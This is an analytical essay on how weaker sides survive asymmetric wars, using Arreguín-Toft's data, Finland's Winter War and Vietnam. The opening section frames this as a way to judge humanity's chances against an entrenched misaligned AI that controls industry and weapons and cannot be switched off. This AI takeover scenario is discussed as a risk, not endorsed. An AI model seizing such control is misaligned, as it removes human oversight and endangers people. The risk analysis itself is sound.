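# How materially weaker belligerents have won or survived, and whether the same factors would work against an entrenched AI

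## What counts as being weaker, what counts as winning, and how often the weaker side does

In an asymmetric war, one side has far more material resources than the other, such as people, soldiers and factories. The side with more usually wins, but Ethiopia beat an Italian invasion in 1896, and North Vietnam outlasted the United States. Finland lost its war with the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40 but kept its government and most of its territory. Historians and political scientists attribute such results chiefly to terrain, limited aims on the stronger side, irregular strategy, outside supply and skill in handling forces.

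The same factors might matter in a conflict with an entrenched AI, though no such conflict has happened. An entrenched AI is a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human ones, that has come to control most industry, computing and weapons and that humans can no longer switch off. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry about this outcome. The AI's opponents would be humans, or a later AI that shares human aims but starts with a much smaller industrial base. Whether past wars are any guide to their chances depends on which factors decided those wars, and that depends on what counts as weak and what counts as winning.

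### The material power ratio

The main dataset on the question is the work of the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured each side's material power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states tend to have commitments elsewhere and cannot throw everything into one fight. If the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's, the war counts as asymmetric. With P for population and F for armed forces:

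material power ratio = ½ × (P of stronger side × F of stronger side) ÷ (P of weaker side × F of weaker side)

The ratio covers what a side could have used, whether or not it did. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that the United States never devoted half its people and half its forces to Vietnam, but he still counts them.

Arreguín-Toft uses Vietnam as his worked example. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying population by troops, both in millions, gives 485 for the United States, which he halves to 242.5, and 4.86 for North Vietnam. He reports the ratio as 49:1 (these rounded inputs give nearly 50:1), or about 53:1 including the allies that sent combat troops.

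The fifty-to-one score corresponds to an ordinary gap of about ten to one. The United States had 10.2 times as many people and 9.8 times as many troops as its enemy. Multiplying those ratios gives about 100, and the halving reduces that to 50. A country that is k times its enemy's size on both counts scores k²/2, so the score grows with the square of the size ratio. Doubling a score and taking its square root gives the ordinary ratio, so 49:1 becomes roughly 10:1.

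By the same arithmetic, a war passes the 5:1 threshold when the two raw ratios multiply to ten, which happens if the stronger side has a little over three times the people and a little over three times the soldiers. That is a real advantage, but smaller than many readers will picture when they hear "asymmetric". Other scholars have set even lower thresholds, such as the 2:1 ratio in material power that T. V. Paul used to study why weak states start wars. The measure also partly double-counts, since soldiers are part of the population. The date of measurement matters too for any country that relies on reservists, because it looks much weaker the day before it mobilises than the day after.

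The formula does not include technology. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, treats technology as something that multiplies or divides power. He accepts that omitting it causes some distortion, for instance over nuclear weapons, but judges the effect on the overall results to be marginal. That may be fair for two hundred wars taken together, but it is less reassuring for any single war.

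### Other ways to measure the gap

Economic output is the obvious alternative measure of strength. Harrison (1998) compared the six great powers of the Second World War and treated population, territory and GDP as the ultimate limits on what a country could put into a war, though its level of economic development also mattered. Arreguín-Toft thought national output was perhaps the most useful single measure, but he didn't use it because the figures go back only to the 1920s and more than half of the wars he studied were earlier.

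Most researchers who study conflict use a composite index instead. The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* says the most commonly used measure in the field is the index from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of statistics on states and their wars. The current edition, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022 and uses six indicators: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The compilers calculate a state's share of the world total for each indicator, then average the six shares. Because the index averages its indicators and Arreguín-Toft multiplies his, it does not inflate the gap in the same way. A state ten times its enemy's size on every indicator scores ten times as high on the index, but fifty times as high on his ratio.

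The index's compilers warn that the quality of its data varies greatly between states and between years. Russia's military personnel for 2000 had been mistyped as 15,200 instead of 1,004, and correcting that one entry cut Russia's share of world power from 0.11 to 0.05. There is also a more basic doubt about what such totals measure. *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis et al., 2000) points to the Soviet Union and Iraq, which some aggregate indicators had ranked as fairly significant powers. The Soviet Union had since collapsed, and Iraq had lost a war within weeks in 1991.

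Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, traces this kind of error to the use of gross figures such as population and GDP, which leave out what a country must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. He would subtract those liabilities and compare what remains, which he estimates roughly by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, which discusses his book, explains that GDP per head serves as a proxy for military efficiency. Because GDP is population times GDP per head, the index equals population times the square of GDP per head. A side outnumbered sixteen to one therefore scores the same as its enemy if it is four times as rich per head.

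Israel was richer per head than Egypt or Syria, so it looks much less weak by Beckley's measure than by a head-count, and its victory in 1967 may be somewhat less surprising. North Vietnam, by contrast, looks far weaker. If Americans were even ten times as rich per head as North Vietnamese (a round number for illustration), the gap on his measure would be about a thousand to one. The Wilson Quarterly (2010), summarising Beckley's earlier work, called the American loss in Vietnam the most obvious counterexample to it; Beckley suggested it was the exception that proves the rule. One could also conclude that some wars, including Vietnam, depend on things that no inventory of resources would capture.

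Population times soldiers is a nearly meaningless measure of an entrenched AI's strength, since an AI has no population and may not need troops. Industrial output is the measure that applies best to an AI, but the main historical dataset doesn't include it.

The table gives the ratios for the wars most relevant here. All the figures are Arreguín-Toft's or were calculated by dividing one of his by another, and a dash marks a figure his article does not give.

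| War | Weaker side by numbers | Population ratio | Troop ratio | GDP ratio | Material power ratio | Dataset's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter War, 1939–40 | Finland, against the Soviet Union | – | – | – | 5:1 or more | Stronger side won |
| Vietnam, from 1965 | North Vietnam, against the United States | 10.2:1 (194 million to 19 million) | 9.8:1 (2.5 million to 256,000) | – | 49:1 (53:1 with US allies) | Stronger side did not win |
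| Six-Day War, 1967 | Israel, against Egypt, Jordan and Syria | – | – | – | 5:1 or more | Stronger side did not win |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Israel, against Egypt and Syria | – | – | – | 5:1 or more | Stronger side did not win |

The entries of "5:1 or more" come from the list's threshold for including a war. A reader could fill in most of the dashes from the yearly population and troop numbers in the Correlates of War files. Those files don't include GDP, so energy use and steel output would have to stand in for it.

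The list of cases does not name the stronger side in each war, but for 1973 it has to be the Arab coalition, judging by population and troops. Yet Arreguín-Toft gives Egypt in 1973, along with Japan at Pearl Harbor, as an example of a limited attack, which he says is most often the choice of weak states that start wars against strong ones. Egypt was larger than Israel, but many people at the time saw it as the underdog. Citing 1973 as a win for the weak therefore requires saying how weakness is measured.

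### The record since 1800

With those cautions in place, the headline figure is that weaker sides won 28.5% of 200 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 2003. Arreguín-Toft also splits the record by half-century, and the winning share climbs throughout. (The counts of wars won follow from his percentages.)

- 1800–49: 11.8%, or 4 wars of 34
- 1850–99: 20.5%, or 16 of 78
- 1900–49: 34.9%, or 15 of 43
- 1950–99: 51.2%, or 22 of 43

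He reports that the trend looks the same over ten-year or five-year periods. He attributes it to weak and strong sides increasingly fighting in mismatched ways, a claim that belongs in a discussion of guerrilla warfare. He also considers other explanations, including the spread of modern weapons, the rise of nationalism and the falling number of authoritarian great powers.

Material strength still predicts the winner most of the time, as Arreguín-Toft says himself. The last claim in the list, that the weaker side has won about half the time since 1950, is more striking, but it rests on 43 wars and a generous idea of winning. Arreguín-Toft records only whether the stronger side won, so stalemates and wars still in progress count as losses for the strong, along with real victories for the weak. His charts then label all of these losses as victories for the weaker side, so the two sides' shares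 add up to 100%, with no column for a draw.

The list in the 2001 article shows how much this matters. It differs slightly from the book's and has 44 wars with a known outcome that began in 1950 or later. The stronger side failed to win 23 of them, or 52%. Four of the 23 look like stalemates: Korea in 1950–53, India and Pakistan in 1965, Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, and the border fighting between China and Vietnam in 1985–87. In two more, the stronger side came back and won. The list ends the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka in 1990 and the Chechen war in 1996, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and Russian forces retook Chechnya from 1999 onwards. If those six don't count as wins for the weaker side, it won 17 of the 44, or 39%. Someone else might draw the line in a different place, but "about half" is too high. The same recount would also lower the figures for the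 earlier half-centuries, so it tells us little about the trend.

Another eight of the 23 are wars of independence against France, Britain or Portugal. Arreguín-Toft allows that colonial wars are arguably a special case, but adds that, if so, whatever makes them special must overcome a large advantage in power. One such feature is that the colonial power could go home. Wars against an opponent with nowhere else to go, or no reason to leave, would belong to a different reference class, so the weaker side's win rate in the late twentieth century would be a poor forecast of their outcomes.

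The count also depends on when the data end. The half-century figures leave out Afghanistan and Iraq, which had only just begun, but the overall figure includes them. That figure, 28.5%, is 57 weaker-side wins in 200 wars, and the four periods already account for all 57, so both wars must be counted as victories for the stronger side. Arreguín-Toft (2005) cited Afghanistan as a war that the United States had won in a few months. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Counting Afghanistan as a win for the weaker side raises the overall rate only to 29%, but it shows the risk of relying on any single entry.

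### Wars that never enter the count

Lists of wars omit weak states that give in without fighting. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union pressed demands on Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. The three Baltic states let Soviet garrisons in, and by the following summer they had lost their independence with almost no fighting. Finland refused, and it is the only one of the four on the list. Weak states presumably fight more readily when they think they have a chance, so the ones that fight are a favourable sample. The size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large. If, for every war in the dataset, another weak state had submitted without fighting, the share of weak states that got their way would fall from 28.5% to about 14%.

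Some of the missing cases would instead raise the weaker side's success rate. A strong state that expects a long war with heavy losses may leave its neighbour alone, a success for the neighbour that no list of wars will include. Weak states also sometimes choose when to fight. Paul counted twenty wars that the weaker side started between 394 BC and 1993, and eleven of them are in Arreguín-Toft's data. On balance, the favourable sample seems the bigger problem for estimating the prospects of a weak party picked at random, though the dataset can't settle this.

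Two rules exclude further cases from the dataset. A conflict must average 1,000 battle deaths a year to count as a war, and Arreguín-Toft drops the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality between start and finish. The second rule would exclude wars in which a powerful ally joined the weaker side, although rescue by an ally is one of the oldest ways for a small state to survive. Even when such a war stays in the dataset, the rescue can go unrecorded. Iraq overran Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out early the next year. The dataset lists this as two wars, Iraq against Kuwait and then the coalition against Iraq, each won by the stronger side, so it does not show that Kuwait, the weakest party, got its country back.

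### Four outcomes for the weaker side

Recording only whether the stronger side won is too coarse here, because a people facing a far stronger enemy may care more about surviving than about winning. It helps to separate four results.

The weaker side wins when it achieves its war aims. North Vietnam did this when American forces left in 1973 and the North took Saigon two years later, and Israel did it in 1967. A war is a stalemate when neither side achieves its aims and the lines end up roughly where they began, as in Korea. The dataset puts victories and stalemates in the same category.

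Survival with losses means that the weaker side keeps its government and most of its territory or people but fails to achieve its aims. Finland in 1940 is the model case. It gave up land it had gone to war to keep but remained independent, unlike its Baltic neighbours. Arreguín-Toft counts the Winter War as a Soviet victory, which is correct in terms of territory gained. His base rate therefore treats Finland as a failure, while Korea, where the line hardly moved in three years of fighting, counts against the stronger side. An ending like Finland's would probably be a very good one for humans or an aligned challenger facing an entrenched AI, but the 28.5% figure does not count such endings as successes.

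The last possibility is delayed defeat, where the weaker side wins or holds out once but the stronger side returns later and defeats it. The dataset counts each round as a separate war, so a people that eventually loses can still add to the number of successes. The Boers of southern Africa beat Britain in 1880–81 but lost both their republics to it in 1899–1902. Tibet survived fighting with China in 1912–13 and 1918, but China took it in 1950–51. Ethiopia beat Italy in 1896, but Italy invaded again almost forty years later and conquered it.

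How much a delay is worth depends on what each side does with it. Forty years of independence matters a great deal to the people who live through it, and a weaker side that grows faster than its enemy might never have to fight again at the same disadvantage. Ethiopia did not close the gap with Italy, which invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and took Addis Ababa within eight months.

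## Terrain that narrows the fight: Finland in 1939–40

Forest, lakes, deep snow and a shortage of roads can confine an attacking army to a few narrow routes, so that the defender fights only the troops and tanks at the front while the rest wait behind them. The attacker's numerical advantage at the point of contact is then much smaller than its overall advantage, and sending more troops up the same road does little to increase it. Terrain can also hide a weaker force, which matters most in guerrilla warfare. That is a separate effect, because a roadblock between two lakes works even when the attacker knows exactly where it is.

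The troops waiting in the queue still matter, because they replace losses. Bad ground also slows anyone who has to cross it. In March 1919, during the Allied intervention in the Russian civil war, British, American and White Russian troops attacked the village of Bolshie Ozerki, in the Arkhangelsk region, through waist-deep snow. They failed, and one company needed about four hours to cover less than five kilometres. Eight days later the Red Army attacked in the other direction, and fewer than 2,000 Allied troops behind log defences held off an estimated 7,000. The snow helped the defenders both times, so a weaker side gains from it only if the stronger side has to move.

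### Soviet demands and the forces on each side

Leningrad lay 32 km from the Finnish border. In October 1939 the Soviet government invited Finnish negotiators to Moscow, where the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, first proposed a mutual assistance pact. When the Finns refused, he asked Finland instead to move its border on the Karelian Isthmus, the neck of land between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga, back to a line 30 km from the city of Viipuri. He also asked it to destroy its fortifications on the isthmus, give up several islands and lease the Hanko peninsula as a military base for 30 years. In return he offered about 5,500 square kilometres of Soviet Karelia, roughly twice the area he was asking for.

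Stalin attended most of the talks and trimmed his terms, but the Finns offered less land than he wanted and no base. Finnish ministers expected more demands to follow any concession, and some thought Stalin was bluffing. Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, who would command Finland's forces, was pessimistic about a war and favoured a deal. The talks ended in November. On 26 November shells fell on a Soviet border post near the village of Mainila, and Moscow blamed Finland. Several Finnish and Russian historians have since concluded that the Soviet security police fired them. The Red Army invaded on 30 November.

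The Soviet Union had about 170 million people and Finland about 3.7 million, a ratio of 46:1. The gap at the front was far smaller. The Red Army invaded with 21 divisions and about 450,000 men against about 300,000 Finnish soldiers, a ratio of 1.5:1. The gap in equipment was much wider. Finland had ten tanks fit for combat and 114 combat aircraft, against at least 2,500 Soviet tanks and a similar number of aircraft. Its stocks of shells, cartridges and fuel would last 19 to 60 days.

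Terrain explains only part of the drop from 46:1 to 1.5:1, because Stalin chose not to send a larger force. Boris Shaposhnikov, the chief of the general staff, had asked for a long build-up and a concentrated attack on the Isthmus, but Stalin wanted Finland to capitulate by his sixtieth birthday on 21 December. Lev Mekhlis, the Red Army's political chief, was among those who expected Finnish workers and peasants to greet the troops with flowers, according to *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, an Unseen Histories interview with the Finnish historian. Stalin's purges had also removed 220 of the 264 officers who commanded divisions or larger forces. Because the invaders were badly led and badly prepared, Finland's early successes don't show how much terrain alone contributed.

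### Suomussalmi and the Raate road

The border ran for about 1,340 km, and north of Lake Ladoga only a handful of unpaved roads crossed it. Finnish planners had expected no more than five Soviet divisions there, but twelve came. The forest confined them to the roads and kept them far apart.

The Finns won their most complete victory at Suomussalmi, a district of 4,000 people near Finland's narrowest point, where the Soviet Ninth Army had orders to cut the country in two. The army's three divisions crossed the border 100 to 160 km apart, with no roads between them, so they could not support each other. The 163rd Division took Suomussalmi village on 7 December, but a Finnish brigade of fewer than 5,000 men stopped it from going further. The Ninth Army then sent the 44th Motorised Rifle Division to join the 163rd along a single dirt road that entered Finland near the village of Raate.

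On 11 December the Finnish commander, Colonel Hjalmar Siilasvuo, set up a roadblock on a ridge between two lakes, about 10 km short of Suomussalmi. Two infantry companies with some extra mortars and guns held it against the whole 44th Division. The division had about fifty tanks, but they were all on one narrow road through pine forest, so it could use only a fraction of its firepower at the front. It had several hundred pairs of skis but nobody trained to use them, so even the infantry could go only a few hundred metres from the road. Finnish ski troops raided the column day and night. Its commander, Vinogradov, concluded that he faced a much larger force, cancelled an attack on the roadblock planned for 28 December and dug in. Meanwhile Siilasvuo, whose force had grown to 11,500, attacked the 163rd Division nearby and broke it in two days.

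The snow would have stopped the Finns too if they had not built roads through it. Near Lake Ladoga they had found that flank attacks through the forest failed beyond about 5 km, because supplies, orders and artillery could not keep up. Siilasvuo's men used a truck with a snowplough to clear a road along a chain of frozen lakes, parallel to the Raate road and 6 to 10 km south of it. Where the plough could not go, they packed the snow down with horses and sledges. These roads let them strike the column as far as 25 km behind the roadblock.

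At 12:30 a.m. on 2 January, a Finnish battalion of about 1,000 men came out of the trees and seized roughly 450 metres of the road. They had stumbled on a Soviet artillery battalion whose guns all pointed west, towards the roadblock. The crews turned two guns round but were killed before they could fire them. By seven that morning the Finns had brought up two anti-tank guns along a fresh sledge track, and soon afterwards these destroyed seven tanks in fifteen minutes.

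About 14,000 Soviet troops were strung out along some 30 km of road, so an average 450-metre stretch held about 200 of them, and the Finns attacked with five times that number. The true local ratio was probably less favourable for the Finns, since the column was densest near the roadblock. But the Finns could choose where to attack, and most of the column could not get there to help.

With the road cut, the division could not bring up food. Finnish patrols hunted its field kitchens and eventually captured or destroyed all fifty-five. The Finns rotated their own men through heated tents after two hours in the cold, while many Soviet soldiers, most of them in summer boots, froze to death in their sleep. A general Finnish attack on 5 January mostly failed. The next day the Finns cut the road in more places and the division broke into fragments. Vinogradov authorised a retreat that evening, hours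 after it had begun.

One Finnish estimate puts Soviet losses at 22,500, counting both divisions and a regiment sent to help them, against about 2,700 Finnish killed, wounded and missing. Estimates for the Raate road alone are 7,000 to 9,000 Soviet casualties and 400 Finnish. All these figures are uncertain because snow covered many of the dead before anyone could count them. The Finns, who were very short of weapons, also captured 43 tanks, 70 field guns and 278 vehicles.

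Finnish soldiers called an encircled pocket a *motti*, their word for a stack of firewood waiting to be chopped. Encirclement was less decisive north of Lake Ladoga, where the trapped Soviet troops dug in, used their tanks as fixed guns and waited for supplies by air. The Finns had too little heavy artillery to break the stronger pockets, so they relied on cold and hunger. Some pockets held out for weeks or months, tying down Finnish troops whom Mannerheim badly needed further south.

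### The Karelian Isthmus in December and February

The direct route to Helsinki ran across the Isthmus. Large bodies of water protected both ends of the Finnish position there, but the land between was too open for forest ambushes. The Finns relied on trenches, log dugouts and a limited number of concrete bunkers, which together became known as the Mannerheim Line.

The line held in December. At Taipale, on its eastern end, Soviet infantry attacked over open ground that Finnish gunners had already measured. The Red Army at first used one division at a time, and a typical attack lasted an hour and left 1,000 dead. In three weeks of fighting there, it suffered more than 10,000 casualties, while the Finns suffered 2,250. At Summa, further west, Soviet tanks drove through the line on 19 December, but no infantry followed them. The Finns stayed in their trenches and later destroyed twenty of the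 stranded tanks. With better cooperation between tanks and infantry, the Red Army might have broken the line before Christmas.

Shaposhnikov stopped the frontal attacks in late December, and Semyon Timoshenko took over the campaign on 7 January with a plan to concentrate on the Isthmus. He raised the force there from ten divisions to 25 or 26. One of his two armies put three-quarters of its strength against 16 km of the line. Soviet troops pinpointed the Finnish bunkers, and one division rehearsed its assault on full-size models. On 1 February their artillery fired 300,000 shells in 24 hours, more than three a second. Finnish gunners had orders to save their ammunition for attacks that threatened them directly.

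After ten days of bombardment the Red Army broke through at Summa, and on 15 February Mannerheim authorised a retreat on the western side of the Isthmus. By 5 March Soviet troops had reached the suburbs of Viipuri, but the Finns still held Taipale.

| Place and date | Soviet troops | Finnish troops | Ratio in troops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelian Isthmus, December 1939 | 250,000 | 130,000 | 1.9:1 | Finns held the line |
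| Ladoga Karelia, December 1939 | – | over 30,000 | 3:1 | Finns stopped the advance |
| Petsamo, on the Arctic coast | – | – | 5:1 | Finns lost the port, then stopped the advance |
| Karelian Isthmus, 11 February 1940 | 460,000 | 150,000 | 3.1:1 | Soviet breakthrough |

Outnumbered about 3:1 in troops, the Finns held in the forests of Ladoga Karelia but lost on the Isthmus. Weapons account for some of the difference, since the Red Army had 3,350 guns and about 3,000 tanks on the Isthmus by then. But the terrain there had also let it concentrate those weapons, which it could not do along the forest roads.

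The Red Army broke through over the same ground that had stopped it in December. A narrow front limits how many men can attack side by side, but not how many shells land on each kilometre or how many weeks the attack lasts. The defender also has to hold every important route, because the attacker can break through on any one that can take a large force, so Finland's victory at Suomussalmi could not save the Isthmus. By midwinter, the lakes, swamps and coastal waters that protected the Finnish positions had also frozen, and tanks could drive over them.

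Part of Finland's early advantage came from the Red Army's surprise at the conditions, and that kind of advantage wears off. The Red Army did not paint its tanks white or issue snowsuits until late January. Tuunainen, in *New approaches to the study of Arctic warfare*, cites a German general who watched German troops make similar mistakes in Finland later in the Second World War and adapt only after hard experience. Tuunainen also stresses that the sub-Arctic forest fighting in this borderland was distinctive, so the Finnish results may not carry over to other difficult terrain. Tibet had high mountains and hardly any roads, but China took it in 1950–51, which suggests that terrain helps only defenders who are trained and equipped to use it.

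### The price of peace

Finland signed a peace treaty in Moscow on 12 March 1940, and the 105 days of fighting ended the next day. By then its artillery was out of ammunition. Estimates of how much longer Finland could have delayed the Red Army on the Isthmus range from a few days to a couple of months.

Under the treaty, Finland ceded the Isthmus with Viipuri, most of Ladoga Karelia, part of the Salla region further north and four islands, and leased Hanko to the Soviet Union for 30 years. It lost 9% of its territory and 13% of its economic assets. This was well beyond what Molotov had asked for in October, and Finland got none of the land he had offered in exchange. Between 422,000 and 450,000 people, about 12% of the population, had to resettle in what remained of the country.

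Finnish historians count 25,904 dead or missing and 43,557 wounded. The Soviet figures are much less certain, and the estimates of the dead, some of which include the missing, have risen over time:

- 48,475, the official Soviet figure of March 1940
- 53,522, from Mikhail Semiryaga in 1990
- 126,875, from Grigoriy Krivosheyev in 1997
- 138,533, from Yuri Kilin in 2012 (his estimate in 1991 was 63,990)
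- 167,976, from Pavel Petrov in 2013, based on an archive database that lists soldiers by name

The last figure seems the hardest to dismiss, because it is based on individual names. History Today's review of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* points out that even a total of just over 120,000 is more than the Soviet Union lost in ten years of fighting in Afghanistan.

By the three highest estimates, the Red Army lost between five and six and a half soldiers for every one Finland lost. That ratio was far too low to win a war of attrition against a country with 46 times the population. Finland had lost about 0.7% of its people, and the Soviet Union no more than 0.1%. Terrain had improved the ratio of losses, but not enough for Finland to sustain the war, so its survival depended on the Soviet Union choosing to stop while it could still fight.

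### A Soviet win, or Finnish survival

Arreguín-Toft counts the war as a Soviet victory, though other historians call it a Soviet failure because Finland stayed independent. He also classes it as a war in which both sides fought the same way, army against army, which in his theory favours the more powerful side. That description fits the Isthmus well but the forests further north less well.

The three Baltic states let Soviet garrisons in rather than fight. The Soviet Union occupied them in June 1940 and had annexed them by August. Their fate suggests that fighting saved Finland, though some 26,000 Finns died.

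The Finnish case is hard to interpret, though, because Stalin's aims are uncertain. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that Stalin wanted something different from Finland than from the Baltic states. He pressed them into assistance pacts, but dropped that idea with Finland and bargained over land. If Kotkin is right, Finland might have kept its independence and avoided the war by accepting the October terms. But if Stalin meant to demand more later, as some Finnish ministers feared, giving up the fortified border would have left the country much easier to take the following summer. The same uncertainty affects any explanation of why Stalin stopped in March.

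### Why Stalin stopped

On 1 December, the day after the invasion, the Soviet Union set up a government for Finland in the captured border village of Terijoki. Its head was Otto Wille Kuusinen, a Finnish communist who had been living in Moscow. The new government announced that it would move to Helsinki as soon as the Red Army arrived there. The political scientist Dan Reiter takes this as evidence that Moscow wanted regime change and total victory. The military preparations also suggest this. The main Soviet army had orders to advance through Viipuri to Helsinki, and the 44th Division had brought a band for the victory parade.

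Historians who think Stalin's aims were limited from the start can point to the bargaining in October 1939. He offered land in exchange for the territory he wanted and reduced his terms more than once, which makes little sense if he had already decided to take all of Finland. The Russian historian A. Chubaryan reported in 2002 that no document in the Russian archives showed a plan to annex Finland. Molotov privately told a Soviet ambassador in November that the new government would not be a Soviet one, and that the purpose was to secure Leningrad.

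But most of this evidence is about annexation. It doesn't rule out a plan to replace the Finnish government with an obedient one, and Molotov's remark more or less confirms that there was one. The Kuusinen government may also have served as a pretext or a bargaining chip, but the orders to take Helsinki suggest that it was meant to rule. A puppet government might not have left Finland independent for long, either. In the Baltic states, the governments Moscow installed in June 1940 asked to join the Soviet Union within weeks.

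The defeats of December led the Soviet leadership to abandon its wider aim. It began scaling back its objectives late that month, and on 29 January Molotov dropped Kuusinen and told the government in Helsinki that he was willing to negotiate. This was three days before the great bombardment and nearly two weeks before the breakthrough, when the army had little to show for two months of fighting. Soviet losses are the simplest explanation for that decision. The war was also embarrassing, since the League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union and Stalin worried about his army's reputation.

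Cost is a weaker explanation for why Stalin settled in March, when his army was winning. In one account of an argument in Moscow, the commanders wanted to press on, but party leaders replied that the war was too expensive and that a revolution might give them Finland later. The approaching thaw was another reason to end the war, because it threatened to bog the army down in the forests.

Soviet fear of Britain and France probably mattered too. On 29 January the Allies agreed on a plan to send 100,000 British and 35,000 French troops through Norway and Sweden. Their main purpose was to cut Germany off from Swedish iron ore, and the route from the port of Narvik to Finland passed through the ore fields. Norway and Sweden refused to let the troops through, and the war ended a week before the first landings were due. The plan came too late to explain why Molotov had dropped Kuusinen, but Soviet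 intelligence overestimated the danger of Allied intervention in February and March. According to History Today, Rentola gives Finland's political guile as much credit as its arms. The expedition never sailed, but the threat of it may have helped the Finns more than the few weapons that did arrive.

The evidence for a German threat is thinner. Germany had assigned Finland to the Soviet sphere in the pact of August 1939, and during the war it blocked most arms shipments to the Finns. But it wanted the fighting to end, because an Allied landing would have endangered its ore supply, and it had told Sweden that it would invade if Allied troops arrived. A longer war could therefore have brought German troops close to the Soviet border as well. Leon Trotsky suggested that Hitler would have seen a Soviet occupation of Finland as a threat to his own plans in the north, but Trotsky wrote from exile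 and had no access to Stalin's reasoning.

On balance, Stalin seems to have begun the war intending to replace the Finnish government and to have given that up because the Finns made the losses too great. He could give it up because a new border satisfied his concern for Leningrad. His aims in March 1940 were therefore partly a result of Finnish resistance, and they don't explain Finland's survival apart from the terrain and the fighting.

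Finland joined the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, hoping to recover its lost land. In June 1944 the Red Army attacked again with about 450,000 men, against 75,000 Finns on the Isthmus at the start. It retook the territory, but the armistice still left Finland independent. The historian William Trotter argues that Stalin could have conquered the whole country fairly easily at that point, and considers this the strongest evidence that he never meant to. But Stalin's restraint is weaker evidence of his aims in 1939 than it seems, because by 1944 he also had to finish a war against Germany and knew how hard invading Finland could be.

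## Limited aims and unequal stakes: North Vietnam

Finland survived partly because the Soviet Union could settle for less than the whole country. Other strong states have given up their aims entirely and withdrawn from wars they were not losing on the battlefield, as France did in Algeria in 1962 and the United States did in Vietnam in 1973. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argued that such retreats follow from the gap in power itself, even though a bigger gap would seem to make winning easier.

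### Mack's argument, step by step

Most of Mack's cases are wars in which an industrial power fought a local movement overseas. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The weaker side cannot invade the stronger side's homeland, but the stronger side can occupy the weaker side's. Only the weaker side is fighting for survival.
2. A government whose country is safe cannot put the war ahead of everything else, so the war competes with its other goals for money, soldiers and political support. The government also expects to win easily and sees no need to mobilise fully.
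3. If the weaker side avoids defeat, the costs mount with nothing to show for them. The government may have to raise taxes or conscript young men. Soldiers become less willing to risk their lives, critics attack the morality of the war, and the quarrel at home becomes a cost in its own right.
4. The groups that want to leave gain the upper hand, and the stronger side withdraws with its army undefeated.

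Arreguín-Toft calls the pressure in the last two steps political vulnerability, the chance that a side's own public or elites force it to stop fighting before the enemy defeats it militarily.

On this view, a battle matters mainly for its effect in the stronger side's home country. In 1954 the Viet Minh, the Vietnamese independence movement, destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. The battle involved only 3% of the French forces in Indochina, but the defeat left the French government unable to continue the war. In 1957 the French army won the battle for Algiers, the capital of Algeria, but the torture it used to win helped turn people in France against the war. Mack assumes that the weaker side has avoided defeat and asks how it then wins. How it survives is a separate question, and the usual answer is guerrilla warfare.

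Most of the losers in the wars Mack studied were democracies, but he argued that the same dispute would arise in closed regimes, mostly within the elite. He pointed to Portuguese technocrats who wanted closer ties with Europe and saw the African wars as an obstacle. In early 1974 dictatorships still seemed immune to such defeats. Soviet troops had crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Portugal, the weakest of the colonial powers, was still fighting in Africa. Army officers overthrew the Portuguese regime before Mack's article appeared, and its African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

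Mack was also confident that Britain would leave Northern Ireland, writing that the question was no longer whether to withdraw but when and how. British troops continued operations there until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. Mack had named two things that slow a withdrawal: settlers whose own survival is at stake, and strong interests that fall short of survival. Northern Ireland arguably had both, so his theory could accommodate the outcome, though it had not led him to expect that outcome.

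### Three separate reasons for restraint

Limited aims, low stakes and fear of a third party can each lead a strong state to hold back. They often occur together but affect the weaker side in different ways.

The stronger side has limited aims when the weaker side could meet its demands and survive, for example by giving up a province or ending a rebellion. Resistance is then less dangerous, but surrender is more attractive, so limited aims do not always help the weaker side to win. When failure would hurt the stronger side little, its stakes are low and it tends to give up sooner. Fear of a third party restricts the stronger side's methods however badly it wants to win, but only while the third party looks dangerous.

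In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union had limited aims but a large stake in the outcome. It wanted to restore an obedient communist government, not to annex the country. But Czechoslovakia was an industrial supplier and a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border. Mack adds that Moscow feared the Czechoslovak reforms would spread to other satellite states and eventually to the Soviet Union itself. The Soviet leadership did not tire of the operation, and the resistance collapsed quickly.

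### What the United States wanted in Vietnam

By 1965 the communists were close to winning in South Vietnam. The United States sent combat troops to keep the South a separate, non-communist state, but did not aim to overthrow the communist government in the North. Mueller (1980) points out in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* that North Vietnam could have pulled back at any time and kept its own state.

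Although those aims were limited, most American leaders saw South Vietnam as vital. Even the journalist David Halberstam, later a prominent critic of the war, wrote in 1965 that it was perhaps one of only five or six truly vital countries. In a memorandum that March, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, attributed 70% of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% to keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10% to giving its people a better life. If he was right, most of the stake came from the commitment the United States had already made.

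The stakes for the United States also fell during the war, for reasons unrelated to the fighting. From late 1965 the Indonesian army destroyed the country's communist party, and China soon turned inward during the Cultural Revolution. Mueller thinks these events made further communist advances in the region less likely, so holding South Vietnam seemed less important.

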